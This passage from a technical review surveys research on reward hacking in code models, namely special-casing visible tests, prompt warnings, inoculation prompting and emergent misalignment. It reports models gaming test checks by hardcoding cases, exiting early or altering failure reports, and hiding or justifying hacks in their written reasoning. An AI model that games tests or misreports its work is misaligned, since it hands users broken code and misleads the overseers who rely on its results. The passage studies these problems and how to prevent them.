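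Filtering demonstrations can't remove a tendency to hack that comes from another source, though. Two of the eight models learned to hack without seeing any demonstrations, and the others could still earn reward by hacking. It would be safer to filter the demonstrations and also score on hidden cases where possible.

Xiaomi's developers describe a similar combination in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). They noticed reward hacking tendencies in early experiments and added training data meant to correct them. They also had a separate agent search the training environments for leaked solutions and other weaknesses, fixed what it found, and repeated the search until the agent found no more working exploits. Most of this work concerned agents that retrieve published fixes, which is a different problem from copying visible test cases.

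### Telling the model not to do it

A warning in the prompt is the easiest remedy to apply, but in the puzzle it hurt the model's ability to solve the task honestly. Khalifa and colleagues tried a mild instruction not to change the checker and a stricter one that said any tampering would invalidate the solution. Both reduced hacking faster than the penalties did. The model's honest success rate settled at around 40 percent with the mild warning and fell to zero with the strict one, so the strict warning's low hacking rate means little.

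Hu and colleagues found that warnings were less reliable. They trained four models on hard programming problems, with prompts that described three ways to defeat the test software. The prompts used five framings, ranging from requesting the hacks to prohibiting them. Prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking, but all four models still learned it. Under the prohibitions, the models' written reasoning often left out the hack or presented it as legitimate. One model could identify the methods as reward hacks, yet it described its own use of them as a way to prevent hacking.

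The same experiments show why secure test software doesn't solve special-casing. Hu and colleagues also ran a stricter check that blocked all three methods. It called each function directly on the same test inputs and compared the outputs with the expected ones. Some programs by the two Qwen models still passed, mainly because they had hardcoded the test cases. Catching them would have required different inputs.

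### When the training answers are all honest

Removing every special-cased answer from the training data may not be enough to prevent special-casing. In a 2025 experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming exercises with visible test cases, one of which was wrong. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and it special-cased in 28 percent of its answers.

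The researchers then built a training set of 146 answers without special-casing. They sampled up to ten answers per exercise, used a language model to remove the special-cased ones, and checked the rest by hand. GPT-4o-mini special-cased more often on new exercises of the same kind when they fine-tuned it on these answers without the system prompt, and less often when they fine-tuned it on the same answers with the system prompt.

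Hacks that the filter missed are unlikely to be the main cause of the effect. The manual check found two or three that the language model had overlooked, and the researchers removed them. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked either an honest program or a special-cased one, so there was no doubt about which answers were honest.

A more plausible explanation is that the model learned from the reasoning that came with the answers. In half of the reasoning texts the model mentioned the test cases, and in about a third it said it intended to pass them. In one, it considered a special branch for the wrong test before writing the correct function. Fine-tuning without the system prompt taught the model to think this way without being asked, and it sometimes acted on those thoughts.

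Another possibility is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text the same model wrote, even though the text doesn't visibly express it. The researchers tested this by training other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Special-casing rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which often special-cased before this training. In every model, though, fine-tuning without the system prompt led to more special-casing than fine-tuning with it. Subliminal learning alone probably wouldn't carry over to all these models, but it could have strengthened the effect in GPT-4o-mini.

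The most informative test would be to train on the programs without the reasoning. If the effect disappeared, the reasoning would be the likely cause. The researchers agreed that this test would be valuable but hadn't run it.

They also found that training on honest answers with the system prompt removed produced nearly as much special-casing as training on dishonest answers with the prompt kept. This is less alarming than it sounds, because keeping a request for special-casing in the prompt can weaken what the model learns from dishonest answers, so the comparison isn't with ordinary training on hacks. Still, if the shop uses a prompt that pushes a model to pass its ten cases by any means, it shouldn't remove that prompt and assume the remaining honest answers are safe to train on.

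### Asking for special-casing during training

Inoculation prompting uses the same effect in the opposite direction. The customer asks for the unwanted behavior in the training prompts and leaves out the request afterwards. If the request already accounts for a lookup table in the answer, training is less likely to make the model write lookup tables by default.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether training can discourage special-casing while test cases stay visible, using MBPP's short Python exercises. Each prompt included one test case, and each training answer was a function that returned that case's expected output. During supervised fine-tuning, the researchers added an instruction, such as a request for code that works only on the printed case. They then removed the instruction and scored the model's new programs on the visible case and two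 hidden ones.

The researchers trained Qwen2-7B only on special-cased answers, but with two of the four instructions it wrote more correct programs than before training. They think it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from these answers without learning to special-case. When half of the training answers were correct, the trained model did better than the original with all four instructions. Another model, Mixtral Instruct, wrote slightly more correct programs with all the instructions.

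Their measure of reward hacking counts any program that passes the visible case but fails a hidden one, so it includes honest mistakes. The increase in correct programs is stronger evidence. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write in C#, worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from changing the training prompt. Adding an inoculation instruction to clean training data did not noticeably harm the model's coding performance.

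#### Why it might work

Wichers and colleagues offer a simple model of the effect. Let h be how often the model special-cases before training, h_r how often it does so when asked, and H how often the training answers do. After training with the request, the predicted rate without the request is

h + k × (H − h_r)

where k measures how far a change learned under one prompt carries over to another. Suppose a model special-cases 5 percent of the time normally and 80 percent of the time when asked, and all the training answers are special-cased. If k is 1, the predicted rate is 5 + (100 − 80) = 25 percent. Without the request, training would push the rate towards 100 percent. The request helps because the model already does most of what the training answers demonstrate, so there is less left to learn.

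Under the formula, the best instruction is the one that makes the untrained model special-case most often. For Mixtral, how strongly an instruction elicited special-casing correlated only moderately (0.57) with how well it worked in training. For Qwen2-7B, none of the instructions elicited any special-casing before training, so the formula predicts no protection, yet inoculation still worked. The formula may describe part of the effect, but it can't explain the paper's main coding result.

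#### A less favorable result

Khalifa and colleagues tried the method with reinforcement learning. During training, they told the model exactly how to replace the checker, and it did so nearly every time. Without the instruction, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B almost never hacked. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved fewer puzzles honestly early in training and only partly recovered. Penalties and filtered demonstrations preserved its performance much better.

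The difference probably comes from how each kind of training gets its answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the answers are fixed in advance, so the request changes only the prompt. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own answers, so a successful request makes most of them hacks and leaves few honest solutions to learn from. If the shop asked for lookup tables while scoring on the printed cases, most answers would earn a reward of 1, the advantages would shrink to nearly zero, and the policy would learn little about discounts.

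Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, describe another way the method can reduce useful learning. If every training example has the same added prompt, the model may show the skills and unwanted habits it has learned only when that prompt is present. They evaluated a simple countermeasure, rewording the prompt across examples. Khalifa and colleagues used one fixed instruction, so this problem could have contributed to their result, but they didn't test for it.

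A general instruction that permits hacking without explaining how may be less disruptive. Mallen, one of Wichers's co-authors, notes that supervised fine-tuning seems to need specific instructions, while general ones have worked well in reinforcement learning. But the evidence for general instructions mostly concerns whether hacking leads to other bad behavior, and it doesn't show that they would stop a policy from special-casing visible tests.

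The method is easy to use on a hosted service because the customer only has to change the prompts in the dataset. But the customer needs to know which behavior to ask for, and Wichers and colleagues found early signs that the protection weakens with longer training. One of their models, Qwen2.5-7B, also became more likely to special-case when asked, which matters if the model's users can write their own prompts.

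### Does it lead to other kinds of misbehavior?

Some researchers worry more about what else a model learns from writing bad code than about the code itself. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior to misbehave in unrelated situations, for instance by deceiving users or helping with harmful requests. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues reported this after fine-tuning models on demonstrations of hacks on harmless tasks. Most of their training examples were deliberate hacks, as Khalifa and colleagues point out, so the proportion of hacks was far higher than in a dataset of legitimate solutions with a few lookup tables.

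MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found the same problem in reinforcement learning in 2025. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to hack coding environments went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Inoculation prompting was the most reliable remedy the Anthropic team tried. But the hacks that Hu and colleagues took from this work attack the software that runs the tests. A program can end the test run before any test fails, return an object that counts as equal to everything, or change how failures are reported. None of these involves copying a visible test case, and a model may well treat a lookup table as a much milder form of cheating.

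Jose and Stastny's own experiment comes closer to special-casing. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, taken from ImpossibleBench. The prompt hinted at two hacks, hardcoding the test cases and exiting before the tests ran. By the end of training, the models that learned to hack did so almost every time. They also scored higher on evaluations of misaligned behavior, such as whether a model would frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models trained without the loopholes didn't show this increase.

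Models given an inoculation prompt that described hacking as acceptable still hacked during training, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that never learned to hack. The researchers also tried to prepare a model for reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. Its answers then described hacking favorably, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models that were not trained on the documents.

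Jose and Stastny don't separate the results by type of hack, so they can't show whether hardcoding alone would have caused the misalignment. To find out, researchers could train some models in an environment that allows only hardcoding and others in an environment that allows only early exits, then compare them.

A replication by the UK AI Security Institute had less clear results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found serious misalignment in some training runs but not consistently. Models trained with a prompt that asked them to hack had the highest average rate, although inoculation should have lowered it. In a discussion of the results, Golechha and colleagues agreed that low rates and wide error bars made it hard to draw conclusions about inoculation.

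Inoculation may also hide misalignment instead of preventing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that told it to be malicious. The models still misbehaved under some harmless system prompts. Although writing insecure code differs from special-casing, a customer who uses inoculation should still test the finished model with several system prompts, including those used in deployment.
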